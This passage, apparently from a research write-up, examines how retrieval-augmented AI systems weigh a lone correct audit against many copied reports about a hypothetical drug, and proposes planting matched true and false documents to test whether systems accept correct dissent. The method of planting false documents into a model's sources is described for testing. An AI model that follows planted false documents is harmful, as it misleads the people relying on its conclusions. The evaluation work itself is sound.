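| RGMem | A summary giving 18, plus any stored facts that a search finds | Probably the right conclusion | Probably the wrong conclusion, unless the system finds and uses the audit |
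| SCEPTER | Both claims, if the rule detects the conflict | Conflict disclosed | Conflict disclosed, but the conclusion may still be wrong |

Lowering TTS's threshold to 0 would keep the audit, but it would also readmit the four sources that contradicted every claim. A rule based only on agreement can't keep correct dissenting sources and reject incorrect ones when both have the same pattern of agreement.

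### Weighing independence and quality

In principle, these systems should weigh sources by independence and quality instead of counting them. Suppose that the figure must be either 18 or 41, that both are equally likely at the start, and that each document is right 80% of the time. Nine reports give one figure and an audit gives the other. If all ten documents are independent, the odds are 4⁸, or about 65,000 to 1, in favour of the nine reports. If the nine all copy their figure from the same trial data, they count as one source, and the odds are even. If, in addition, the auditor checked the original records and is right 95% of the time, the odds are nearly 5 to 1 in favour of the audit.

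The filters' guarantees depend on the sources being independent. Jiang and colleagues assume that, once the truth of a claim is fixed, knowing one source's position doesn't help predict another's. Tian and colleagues prove that a majority summary can be more informative than a single observation, but only if the observations are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong. The tarvexin reports are not independent because they all repeat the same miscoded data.

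The findings of Naphade and of Zhao and colleagues on copied sources are good evidence that counting sources can mislead, but there is much less evidence for any particular remedy. Fine-tuning against repetition bias worked on one small model in a test with short tables. SCEPTER counts near-identical claims once when it measures consensus. It would therefore treat 200 copies against one audit as one claim against one, and label the evidence "mixed". But it would count copies separately if their wording differed enough, and it would still list up to 200 papers in support of the merged claim.

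Quality is also hard to measure. SCEPTER weights documents by study type, so it gives a randomised trial more weight than an audit showing that staff miscoded the trial's data. A better measure would depend on whether a document's author had checked the data that the other documents rely on. None of these experiments shows that weighting by independence or quality keeps more correct dissenting documents without also accepting more incorrect ones.

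### Matched true and false plants

To measure that trade-off, a tester needs true and false plants that look alike, so that style doesn't reveal which are true. The collection must also contain evidence that distinguishes them, because without it even a perfect reader could only guess.

For tarvexin, the tester could keep the audit and the 200 reports the same in both versions and change only a hospital log. The audit lists 23 patients whose hospital admissions the staff had recorded as dizziness or fatigue. In the true version, the log shows that all 23 were admitted during the trial. In the false version, it lists 23 different patients from an unrelated trial. Removing the audit from each version gives that version's clean control.

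In both versions, the model should disclose that the audit conflicts with the reports. It should conclude that tarvexin is unsafe only in the true version. The tester should give credit for the conclusions only if the model gets both right, so a model that always ignores or always believes a lone document would score zero.

Suppose a system accepts 60% of true audits and 30% of false ones, and adding an agreement filter reduces these rates to 10% and 5%. On false audits alone, the system seems to improve from 70% correct to 95%. But if each audit is tested in a true and a false version, and the results on the two are independent, the share of pairs the system gets entirely right falls from 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%, to 0.1 × 0.95, or 9.5%. Its sensitivity (d′) to whether an audit is true also falls, from about 0.78 to 0.36. The filter has made the system less likely to accept audits of either kind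 and worse at telling them apart.

A second pair of collections could test whether the system accounts for whether the reports are independent. In one, the 200 reports would repeat figures from a single trial, and in the other, each would describe a separate trial. The audit would cover one trial in both cases. If the audit is correct, it should overturn the conclusion in the first collection but not in the second, where 199 trials would still support the drug's safety.
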